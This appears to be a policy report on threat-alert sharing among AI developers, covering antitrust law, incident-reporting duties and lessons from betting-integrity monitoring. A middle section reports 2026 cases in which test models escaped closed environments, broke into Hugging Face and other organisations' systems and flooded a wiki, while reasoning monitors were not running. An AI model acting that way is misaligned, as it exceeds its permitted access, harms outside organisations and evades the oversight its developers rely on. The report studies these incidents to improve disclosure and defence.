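The list of exclusions is also shorter than the 2015 Act's, omitting customer lists and plans for future competition. Leaving out customer lists makes sense for a law about suspicious accounts, which are often customers' accounts. But the shorter list also leaves more room for abuse, so developers' internal controls would matter more.

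The bill's second exemption would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI to reduce a covered risk, if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. The department would have to keep the notice from the public. According to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, companies must give notice before "any coordinated action". But the bill itself requires notice only for these delays and limits, so companies could exchange alerts without telling the department.

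The text also leaves unclear whether developers may jointly ban a customer. It rules out boycotts under the exemption for sharing but has no similar rule for agreements to limit the use of AI. Developers could argue that refusing a dangerous customer limits use, and that giving notice makes an agreement to do so lawful. According to the sponsors' summary, boycotts stay illegal, so a careful developer would not want to be the first to test this argument.

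The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop companies that failed to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose. The court could also stop a sincere effort if the Attorney General showed that the effort was likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, a shared database of jailbreaks might increase those risks if it kept leaking.

### Where the bill and the defence amendment stand

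The Senate referred its version to the Judiciary Committee, according to Policy Soup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* lists the bill as introduced.

Its supporters had already tried the faster route of amending other bills. Bob Latta, who later led the House bill, proposed a similar exemption in June in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. On 13 July, Schiff and Banks submitted an amendment to the Senate's defence bill, which Congress passes every year. Their text in the Congressional Record protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay. The bill introduced ten days later also protected the agreement to delay, but it dropped "national economic security" from the harms to infrastructure that would count.

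Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. The past tense in that September headline is a reason not to count on the exemption, and antitrust experts were still debating in mid-November whether one was needed. A hub should design its rules to comply with current law rather than rely on any new protection.

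### Agreed slowdowns and the September lawsuit

In September 2026, developers began to talk publicly about slowing down together. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the whole industry to cooperate to slow AI development and improve safety. He suggested that the government issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company did not need to wait for an exemption to start work.

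Six days later, four subscribers sued all four companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. The subscribers argue that the companies agreed to slow progress and that this reduces the value of a paid subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

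The plaintiffs will have to show a real agreement. Four executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily promised one another anything, and a company may slow down for its own reasons. But the legal theory is serious, because customers pay for models that keep improving, and a deal between rivals to slow that improvement resembles a deal to make fewer or worse products. Just Security, which supports an exemption, accepts that coordinated limits on new models could be illegal outright.

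By contrast, when developer A alerts developer B to a jailbreak, B can fix its model and still compete as hard as before. The fix doesn't make subscriptions less valuable unless it causes the model to refuse too many honest questions. The lawsuit is therefore not a reason to stop exchanging alerts.

AI developers can reduce the risk of having to disclose alerts in court cases by exchanging them through a separate channel with its own staff. Plaintiffs in American lawsuits can demand relevant documents from the companies they sue. If the staff who exchange alerts also discuss when to release models, plaintiffs have a good argument for seeing their messages, and the plaintiffs' lawyers may obtain jailbreaks or customers' details.

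Some plans could reduce real dangers but also restrict what customers can buy and when. For example, several developers might want to give the government 90 days to test a model before release, but each fears losing customers if it waits alone. Or they might all limit new models to trusted partners at first, so that nobody can distil one from whichever company opens access earliest. Developers should take such plans to the government separately and keep them out of the alert hub.

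### For and against an exemption

Supporters of the bill include Google, several technology associations and Encode AI, an advocacy group. Encode's co-director Sunny Gandhi argues that when companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent" (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). This is a good argument even for people who distrust the developers, because removing the legal risk would show which companies had been using it as a pretext.

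An antitrust exemption for AI companies faces powerful opposition. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar view from the administration, that the companies want to protect themselves from competitors. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.

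Critics of the industry have reached the same conclusion. Hanley and Rao, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), call the request for an exemption a ruse. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as FTC chair, said that big technology companies' efforts at self-regulation "have been a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

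Other sceptics think the existing law is good enough. Most experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption, though many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. The antitrust lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

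Nearly all of these objections concern slowdowns. The Chamber asked its experts about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, and Law360 describes a request for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. Someone who shares all of these concerns could still support legal protection for sharing a warning about a stolen API key.

Supporters of alert sharing may therefore have made their task harder by putting both exemptions in one bill. Congress could pass the first exemption without the second. The quickest improvement would be a new agency statement like the one from 2014, and the Trump administration promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation. Companies could still face private lawsuits after such a statement, which is the best argument for following it with a narrow law.

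Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, suggest a route that does not require Congress to act. Federal antitrust law generally allows conduct that a state has clearly authorised and actively supervises. New Jersey's betting rules, which give the regulator remote access to the monitor's system, are one example of what supervision could involve. A state that merely invited developers to cooperate, without supervising them, would probably not protect them.

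### Europe and the United Kingdom

An American exemption would not protect a developer in Europe. EU law also distinguishes agreements that restrict competition by their nature from those that a regulator must judge by their effects. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Even receiving information can create a problem. If a rival reveals its pricing plans at a meeting, the law presumes that a company that heard them and stays in the market took them into account, unless the company can prove otherwise. Staff should object at once, leave the discussion and have both actions recorded in the minutes.

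A 2006 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice is encouraging for alert systems. It concerned a Spanish register through which lenders shared information about borrowers' debts and missed payments. The court held that such a register does not in principle restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, lenders can't identify one another through it, and all lenders have access on equal terms.

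An AI hub would meet the second condition if it hid the sender's identity, as the hub in the water-plant case did. The other two are harder to meet because the market for the most capable models is concentrated and a hub with six members leaves out many competitors. Clear membership criteria would help, as would letting smaller developers receive alerts that affect them without paying the full fee.

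British law takes much the same approach, with similar fines. Ministers can also exclude agreements from the main prohibition for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy. They did this in 2020 so that supermarkets could cooperate on food supplies during the pandemic. A developer that wanted to discuss a grave and urgent threat with its rivals could ask for a similar exclusion, but it should not rely on one before ministers grant it.

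### Safeguards that work under existing law

Legal review has to be fast. Just Security reports that long reviews deter busy researchers from asking to collaborate, and an alert that spends a week with lawyers will arrive too late to stop a fast attack. Counsel should therefore approve the alert forms in advance, so that an alert using only the permitted fields can go out immediately. An alert that needs a free-text explanation of a customer's business, or mentions an unreleased model, should go to a lawyer on call.

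The hub should employ its own analysts to remove commercial details from messages before forwarding them. Sending information through the hub doesn't make an illegal exchange legal, because competitors who share prices through an intermediary are as liable as those who share them directly. The hub should therefore delete any information that competitors may not share and tell the sender, rather than keep a private copy.

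Staff who read alerts should have no role in sales, pricing or release planning. A small developer may not have enough people to separate these roles. It could ask the hub to send it only repaired safeguards and test cases, or pay an outside firm to handle account alerts.

Each developer must decide for itself what to do about a customer. The hub shouldn't ask members about their plans, and it should pass on their decisions only after every member involved has decided. In the water-plant case, B's file might record when the user asked for a ransom demand, which rule this broke and which reviewer closed the account. A single message offering to "close ours if you close yours" would make that file much weaker evidence that B decided independently.

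The 48-hour delay in the same case also needs care, because A and B both kept a suspect's account open and tightened their models at the same time. The police should send the request to each company separately, and each should keep a copy. Otherwise, the records would show two rivals changing their service on the same afternoon with no explanation.

Developers need to keep records long enough to use them as a defence. Private plaintiffs in the United States generally have four years to bring an antitrust claim, but alerts in the proposed agreement lapse after 90 days. Developers can delete customers' details from working systems when the alerts lapse and keep a restricted log of who sent what type of message, who made each decision, and why. If a lawsuit begins, they must stop deleting anything relevant to it, and the hub's lawyers should tell every member the same day.

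## Reporting to governments, including a developer's own incidents

A hub can warn other developers, but it lacks a government's power to search a suspect's home, cancel a bet or force a company to hand over its records. Betting operators therefore report to regulators as well as to one another, and many countries require this by law. AI developers are starting to face similar duties. Some of these duties are harder to design because they cover misconduct by a developer's own models.

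### How betting regulators receive reports

An operator with a British licence must tell the Gambling Commission, as soon as reasonably practicable, anything it knows or suspects about a gambling offence, including cheating. It must also report anything that might lead the Commission to cancel a bet. For most major sports, it must also give the governing body enough information to investigate. The licence sets no deadline in hours or days, so people could dispute whether a report made after the match came soon enough.

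The Gambling Commission's Sports Betting Intelligence Unit assesses the risk of each report, gathers more intelligence and then decides case by case what to do, according to the Commission's *Sports betting integrity reports and engagement*. The unit received 587 reports of unusual or suspicious betting in the year to March 2026, up from 501 the year before. The latest figure is about eleven reports a week, few enough for someone to read every one.

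Malta's betting operators file reports through an online portal. The Malta Gaming Authority's *Sports Betting Reporting Mechanism Manual* requires different details depending on the reason for suspicion. If the suspicion concerns one customer, such as a player betting on their own sport, the operator describes the account in its first report. If it concerns a general movement in the market, the regulator requests betting data later, and only if it is investigating the event or helping someone else investigate it. This keeps the first report short and spares most customers from having their records sent to a government.

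The portal also shows the operator the status of its report. "Completed" means that the regulator has notified the sport's governing body, the police or both. "Rejected" means that the regulator needs more information and will contact the operator. A portal for AI developers should copy the status display but replace "Rejected" with a clearer word, because it sounds like a dismissal.

| | Britain | Malta |
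|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Knowledge or suspicion of an offence, or of grounds to cancel a bet | Suspicious betting on an event or by an account |
| Deadline | As soon as reasonably practicable | Up to three days after first noticing it |
| Recipient | The Gambling Commission and, for most major sports, the governing body | The Malta Gaming Authority |
| Next step | Risk assessment, then a decision case by case | Notice to the sport or police, and requests for data if needed |

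### When the developer is at fault

These betting reports are usually about somebody else's conduct, and the bookmaker is often the victim, so it has little to lose by reporting. A developer that reports a scammer is in a similar position, though it may be asked why its safeguards didn't stop the scam sooner. But if a developer's own model breaks into another company's systems, reporting the incident means admitting that it lost control of the model. The developer may then face lawsuits, fines or an order to take a model offline.

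British gambling law has a closer equivalent, a separate duty to report "key events". An operator must tell the Commission within five working days about certain problems in its own business, such as a security breach that exposes customers' data. A fixed deadline is more useful here than in match-fixing cases because a company reporting its own failure has a reason to delay.

### Models that entered other organisations' systems

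Several cases in 2026 tested how developers behave in this position.

| Case | When it began | Who noticed | When the developer went public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, in the week of 13 July | 21 July |
| Claude models and three organisations | April, for the earliest | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents and a German wiki | Spring | Outside researchers | 5 September |

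Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The company had detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that it did not know whose model was responsible.

The models belonged to OpenAI and had got out of a closed environment in which the company was testing their hacking skills. The main one was a research model that OpenAI had never released. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an alert on 19 July led the security team to the agents' activity, and the next day the team connected it to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and made its own role public on 21 July.

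OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet when it was not supposed to. On 5 July, the security team opened an incident after an outage, but those leading the response did not understand the significance of the agents' actions, and the tests resumed. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. It also had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they were not running on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

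The disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 23 July, it began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models entered the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had been told to attack fictional targets and told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

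The wiki case took longer to become public. Researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a wiki for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The day after the researchers published their report, OpenAI confirmed the incident and acknowledged that it had not disclosed it. Its leaders had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

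### Whether a shared alert could have helped

OpenAI's announcement in effect alerted Anthropic, which started looking for incidents of its own and found them within two days. If OpenAI had warned other developers in late May that a model had reached the internet from a closed test, Anthropic might have done its review about eight weeks earlier. It could then have told the organisation affected in April much sooner, and perhaps prevented any incident after the warning.

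But a hub can pass on only what a member recognises as worth sharing. OpenAI's security leaders did not grasp the importance of the May observation, so they could hardly have explained it to Anthropic. A developer needs a rule requiring research staff to report such observations to the people who handle incidents. OpenAI now has automated alerts for misbehaving models. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

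It might have helped more if the victim, Hugging Face, had sent a hub the times of the intrusion and a few technical details on Tuesday 14 July and asked every developer to check for a match. OpenAI might then have made the connection up to six days sooner. Those days mattered because the agents also broke further into OpenAI's own research systems between 13 and 19 July.

But if OpenAI had searched only its customers' accounts, it could have truthfully answered the question with "not our customer", because the intruder was its own test model. Developers therefore need to check their research and testing records as well, and the hub needs a separate reply for a match found there. Betting operators don't need this because their own software doesn't place bets with rivals.

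When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. A hub could also help with this problem by keeping a contact at each developer who can quickly arrange access for a verified victim.

Sharing alerts would have been less help to the organisations that Claude entered. The two that Anthropic reached did not know about the intrusion, so they could not have sent an alert. In such cases, someone has to find the evidence by reading the developer's test logs.

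### The reporting duties that apply to developers

The main laws differ in what triggers a report and how soon it is due. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
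| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | As above |
| | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above |
| | A death | 10 days | As above |
| | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | As above |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
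| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | A new state office within the Department of Financial Services |

After the first report, the code also requires a developer to send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. The first report can therefore be short, as in Malta. Under the Commission's rules, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that it remains to be seen whether this holds in practice.

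California's definition of a critical safety incident covers four situations. O'Melveny, a law firm, lists them:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the files that make it work, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring

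This law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's law and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of an incident.

The fourth situation is the only one that doesn't require harm, but it has other conditions. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, apply them to the Hugging Face breach. The models may have deceived OpenAI, although deception is hard to define for an AI agent. The test wasn't designed to make them deceive it, which supports requiring a report. But the incident must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which is the hardest condition to meet when nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the law arguably required no report.

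California's emergency office agreed. One of its deputy directors told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

The EU's rules require much less extreme harm than California's law does, and a break-in at another company looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under them. But they apply only once a developer has placed a model on the market, and the main model in the Hugging Face case never reached the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out. A good rule would combine the EU's lower threshold with California's coverage of models that a developer uses only internally.

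The European position is not settled, however. The EU AI Act's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, an explanatory passage, refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". That supports a wider reading, although a recital can't create a duty by itself. The Act also exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue about whether the exemption still covers a test that reaches the real world by accident.

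The wiki case exposes a further gap. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines clearly applied. OpenAI has sent the Commission an incident report about the case, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when, and neither side has explained which duty the report was meant to satisfy. The spokesperson said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

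Betting regulators also do more with the reports they receive. Malta passes them to the sport or the police and can alert other licensees. California's office will publish an anonymised summary once a year, starting in January 2027. That may help lawmakers, but a developer whose test environment has the same weakness as the one reported needs to hear within days. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict what officials may pass on about companies' internal use of models. A law that requires developers to report incidents should let the recipient warn every company that may have the same problem, without naming the developer that reported it.

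### The European inquiries and the American task force

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and has used the summer's incidents as an early test of those powers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on Euronews' account, reports that the Office considered the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

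The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing their replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, in which case the Commission would not have to prove that the companies missed a reporting deadline. In October, legal experts had doubted that the Act covers such failures.

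The United States has discussed federal reporting standards but has not adopted any. President Trump's AI task force met on 12 November, and Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, described progress towards national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The group also considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) notes that the account of the meeting mentions no rule on who must report, what triggers a report or when it is due. The task force has a subcommittee on incident reporting and response but has announced no date for a decision.

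On 19 November, a group of 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, launched an AI safety caucus that cited both companies' incidents (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). A developer deciding what to report in the United States must still rely mainly on state law.

### Why a developer would report itself

Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the developers' own accounts. A developer deciding whether to disclose another incident can see what followed earlier disclosures. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress cited it when they proposed giving officials emergency powers over powerful AI systems. California's attorney general has announced an investigation, and European investigations may follow. A company that kept quiet would have avoided these consequences unless someone discovered the incident.

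A company that cared only about money would report an incident if R < pH, where R is the cost of reporting it, H is the cost if the company hides it and others discover it, and p is the probability that they do. If reporting costs $10 million and exposure costs $50 million (invented figures), the company would report only if the chance of discovery were above 20%. The organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so the chance of discovery in their cases may have been lower than that. Anthropic disclosed the incidents anyway, which is to its credit, but a reporting system shouldn't depend on every developer doing the same.

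A government can change each part of the calculation. If it promised lower penalties to companies that report promptly, and this cut R to $4 million, reporting would be worthwhile at an 8% chance of discovery. If it left R at $10 million but raised H to $200 million by punishing concealment more heavily, reporting would be worthwhile at 5%. It could also raise p by having outside auditors inspect test logs. Competition authorities already use the first two methods against price-fixing cartels, by giving immunity to the first member that confesses and fining the others heavily.

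OpenAI has its own disclosure scheme, a misalignment reporting framework published on 16 September. It covers unauthorised actions by models and failures that cast doubt on OpenAI's published safety claims, both in training and after release. Incidents can qualify even if they cause no harm and aren't part of a pattern. This would fill the gap that the wiki case exposed, at least for OpenAI. But OpenAI decides which incidents qualify, and it cautions that individual reports don't show how often its models misbehave. Customers shouldn't assume that a developer that publishes no reports is safer than one that publishes ten.

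Outside investigators can add credibility to a developer's account of an incident, but the limits on what they may examine matter. OpenAI let two research non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, study the Hugging Face incident. According to Mission Local, the company limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had seen irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. They could therefore explain much of what the models did, but could not judge whether OpenAI's managers should have stopped it.

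The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. A company that already discloses its incidents benefits from a law that requires its competitors to do the same.

### Compulsory reports or confidential ones

The case for voluntary reporting rests mainly on speed and candour. Laseter, quoted in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), argues that policy should aim for the fastest possible disclosure and cooperation on repairs. Rules that discourage voluntary reports could leave both governments and companies knowing less about new kinds of failure. The Frontier Model Forum has a related concern that a report due within days may be unreliable if officials expect it to explain the cause. It also warns that sharing must not itself trigger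 a duty to report.

Critics reply that voluntary reporting lets companies choose what the public learns. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the European policy think tank cep, calls the willingness of two companies to disclose technical information "a weak foundation for a security regime". It cites aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on both test flights and ordinary flights. A developer could also report an embarrassing incident through a confidential channel and then say that it had been open about it.

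Both sides have a point, and aviation shows how to accommodate them. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty, which gives pilots a good reason to report near-misses. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and operators must report accidents to a separate investigator, so pilots can't use the confidential system to hide a crash.

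AI developers could have the same division if the duty to report depended on what happened, not on whom the developer had told. Sharing a near-miss with a hub would not make it reportable, and a developer that shared a reportable incident would still have to report it to the government. Officials could demand the developer's own logs but not the message it sent to the hub. This would address the Forum's warning without letting companies use the hub to hide serious incidents.

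A question from a hub can trigger a legal reporting deadline. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and a developer may discover it because a hub asks whether one of its models was in someone's network. Developers may dislike this, but if such questions could not trigger the deadline, developers would have a reason to ignore them. The law could instead count the 15 days from when the developer confirms that its model was involved, with a limit of three days for checking, as in Malta.

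The hub's staff may also learn that a member has failed to report. If the hub had to inform the government every time, members would tell it less. The hub could instead remind the member of its duty in writing, keep a copy for the auditor, and go to the authorities itself only when someone's life was in danger. In its slides for a presentation in May, the Frontier Model Forum says it has no involvement in mandatory reporting. That keeps its role clear, but leaves open what its staff would do if they learned of an unreported break-in.

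The following table is a proposal for who should hear about each kind of event, and when.

| Event | First to hear | Notice to government | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model enters an outside system without permission | The affected organisation, within 24 hours | A short notice within 72 hours, even if the cause is unknown | A warning to other developers at once, and a full report within 60 days |
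| A model gets out of a test environment but reaches no outside system | The hub, in confidence | A summary every three months, without a public name | Other developers check their own tests |
| A customer uses a model to cause serious harm | The victim and the police | Within the deadline in law | An alert to other developers, unless the police ask for a delay |

The affected organisation is notified first because it can change its passwords and close the weakness. OpenAI would have met the 24-hour limit, or come close, because it notified Hugging Face the day after making the connection. Anthropic would have missed it by about two days, because it found its incidents on a Friday and sent its notices the following Monday.

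Developers submitting the quarterly summaries would need to meet minimum standards for testing and monitoring. Otherwise, a developer could shorten its list of near-misses by looking for fewer of them. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that companies may skip risk assessments if only an assessment can trigger a report. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what their agents did. Full publication could reveal attack methods and private data, but independent investigators should be able to see those records, including those from before the date a company says the trouble began.

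## Judging whether the system detects anything

A hub can send hundreds of alerts a year while missing most wrongdoing or flagging mostly innocent people. Betting monitors have published results for long enough to show which numbers help identify these failures and which are misleading.

### What IBIA's figures count

These are IBIA's current totals of suspicious alerts sent to sports bodies, regulators and police.

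| Year | Alerts |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 236 |
| 2022 | 285 |
| 2023 | 187 |
| 2024 | 232 |
| 2025 | 300 |

IBIA reported 70 alerts in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *Q1 Integrity Report 2026* (2026), then 76 in the second and 67 in the third. The nine-month total was 213, compared with 227 in the same months of 2025. Quarterly counts are small enough that one sport can noticeably change the total. For example, table tennis produced 22 alerts in the third quarter of 2025 and three in the fourth.

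IBIA's *Football and tennis continue to dominate suspicious betting activity* (2026) also reports outcomes for 2025. Sports bodies announced sanctions that year against 24 players, teams and officials in cases that used IBIA's data. The sanctions involved 54 matches proven to be corrupt.

The 54 matches and 300 alerts don't show that 18% of alerts are right. The matches come from cases that ended in 2025, and many of the alerts behind them probably date from earlier years. A single player may also have fixed a dozen matches, so one successful case can add a dozen to the total. IBIA says its data contributed to these findings, but that doesn't mean an IBIA alert started each case. An alert that has led to no sanction isn't necessarily false, because investigators may still be working on it, may lack evidence or may never have looked into it.

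The results by sport show how much depends on the investigators.

| Sport | Alerts in 2025 | People and teams sanctioned in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 110 | 3 |
| Tennis | 74 | 16 |
| Esports | 34 | 2 |
| Table tennis | 34 | 0 |
| Basketball | 27 | 0 |
| Other sports | 21 | 3 |

The tennis integrity agency follows up every alert, which probably explains the sport's lead better than differences in alert quality do. By contrast, all 34 table tennis alerts concerned events outside the international federation's competitions, where it may be unclear who could punish a fixer. AI alerts will have the same problem if the suspect lives in a country whose police take no interest.

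### Totals that change after publication

IBIA first reported 219 alerts for 2024 and 268 for 2022, according to Focus Gaming News' *IBIA: uptick in suspicious betting alerts in 2024*. Both totals have since grown by about 6%. Such revisions can distort a trend. The 300 alerts in 2025 are a 37% rise from the original 2024 figure, but only a 29% rise from the revised one.

The alert count for the second quarter of 2024 changed much more. IBIA first reported 90 alerts, about half of them in esports, and then 91. A year later, Sports Betting Operator's *Alert levels up* gave 57 for the same quarter. According to SoloAzar, IBIA had said that the surge in esports alerts came mainly from one linked case, so IBIA may later have merged many of those alerts. The early figures for January to September 2024 add up to about 226, more than the 219 that IBIA first published for the whole year.

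Whether alerts rose or fell depends on the baseline. IBIA's *Q2 Integrity Report 2025* (2025) counted 69 alerts, which is 24% below one baseline of 91 but 21% above another of 57.

An AI hub will face this problem constantly, because a distillation campaign run through 5,000 accounts could count as one case or as 5,000 alerts. The hub should publish both counts, show the original figures beside the revised ones, and explain any large change.

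### Why Sportradar counts nearly four times as many

Sportradar's *Sports Integrity Strengthens as Global Match-Fixing Declines in 2025* (2026) reports 1,116 suspicious matches in 2025 among more than a million monitored events. The gap between Sportradar's count and IBIA's varies greatly by sport and region.

| 2025 | IBIA alerts | Sportradar suspicious matches |
|---|---|---|
| All sports | 300 | 1,116 |
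| Football | 110 | 618 |
| Basketball | 27 | 233 |
| Tennis | 74 | 78 |
| Table tennis | 34 | 65 |
| Events in Europe | 104 | 385 |
| Events in Asia | 40 | 351 |

IBIA counts alerts that begin with its members' customers or with a question from a partner. Sportradar counts matches, and it monitors odds at over 600 bookmakers and account data from hundreds of operators. This may explain why the gap is so wide in Asia, where much of the betting is with companies outside IBIA. Each also sets its own threshold for what is suspicious. Sportradar's *Integrity in Action* (2026) warns that its figures are only indicative, because the company doesn't monitor every sport or competition in the same way.

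So the larger number doesn't show that Sportradar is better at finding fixes, or that it raises more false alarms. The missing figure is the number of matches that both monitors flagged. If the 74 tennis alerts and 78 tennis matches were nearly all the same matches, each monitor's results would support the other's, but if only ten were the same, both monitors would probably be missing many fixes.

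### Why alerts can rise while wrongdoing falls

Four organisations published counts for roughly the same period, and they disagree even about the direction.

| Source | What it counts | Previous year | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Copenhagen | Notices in its logbook | 797 | 1,137 |
| IBIA | Alerts sent to authorities | 232 | 300 |
| Gambling Commission (year to March) | Reports received | 501 | 587 |
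| Sportradar | Suspicious matches | 1,128 | 1,116 |

The Council of Europe's *Webinar "Sports Manipulation in 2025"* (2026) calls the increase in the logbook worrying. It may be, but a change in any of three quantities could have caused it. The number of alerts is F × r ÷ p, where F is the number of matches fixers corrupt, r is the share of those matches that monitors catch, and p is the share of all alerts that are correct.

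Suppose 100 matches are fixed in a year, monitors catch half of them, and half of all alerts are correct. The monitors send 100 alerts. The next year, new members join and the monitors catch 60%, but only 90 matches are fixed. If half of all alerts are still correct, the monitors send 108, so alerts have risen by 8% although fixing has fallen by 10%.

IBIA links its 29% increase to wider coverage and better analysis. It had nearly 50 member companies in 2023, over 70 when it reported on 2024, and has more than 90 now. The Gambling Commission describes its count as an indicator of both risk and vigilance. It dealt with 173 betting licensees in the latest year, up from 96 two years earlier, and some of the extra reports may come from operators that have become vigilant. A low count is also ambiguous. According to *MGA Review*, Malta's regulator found that an operator may report little because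 it accepts only small bets, which leaves a fixer little to gain.

A hub can remove part of this ambiguity by also counting alerts from only the firms that were members in both years. If that count stays flat while the total rises, the new members probably account for the increase.

Dividing by the number of matches doesn't solve the problem either. Sportradar reports that its rate of suspicious matches improved from one in 608 to one in 709. Multiplying the number of suspicious matches by 608 or 709 gives the total number of matches behind each rate. The 2023 figures come from Australasian Leisure Management.

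| Year | Suspicious matches | Published rate | Matches implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,329 | 1 in 467 | About 621,000 |
| 2024 | 1,128 | 1 in 608 | About 686,000 |
| 2025 | 1,116 | 1 in 709 | About 791,000 |

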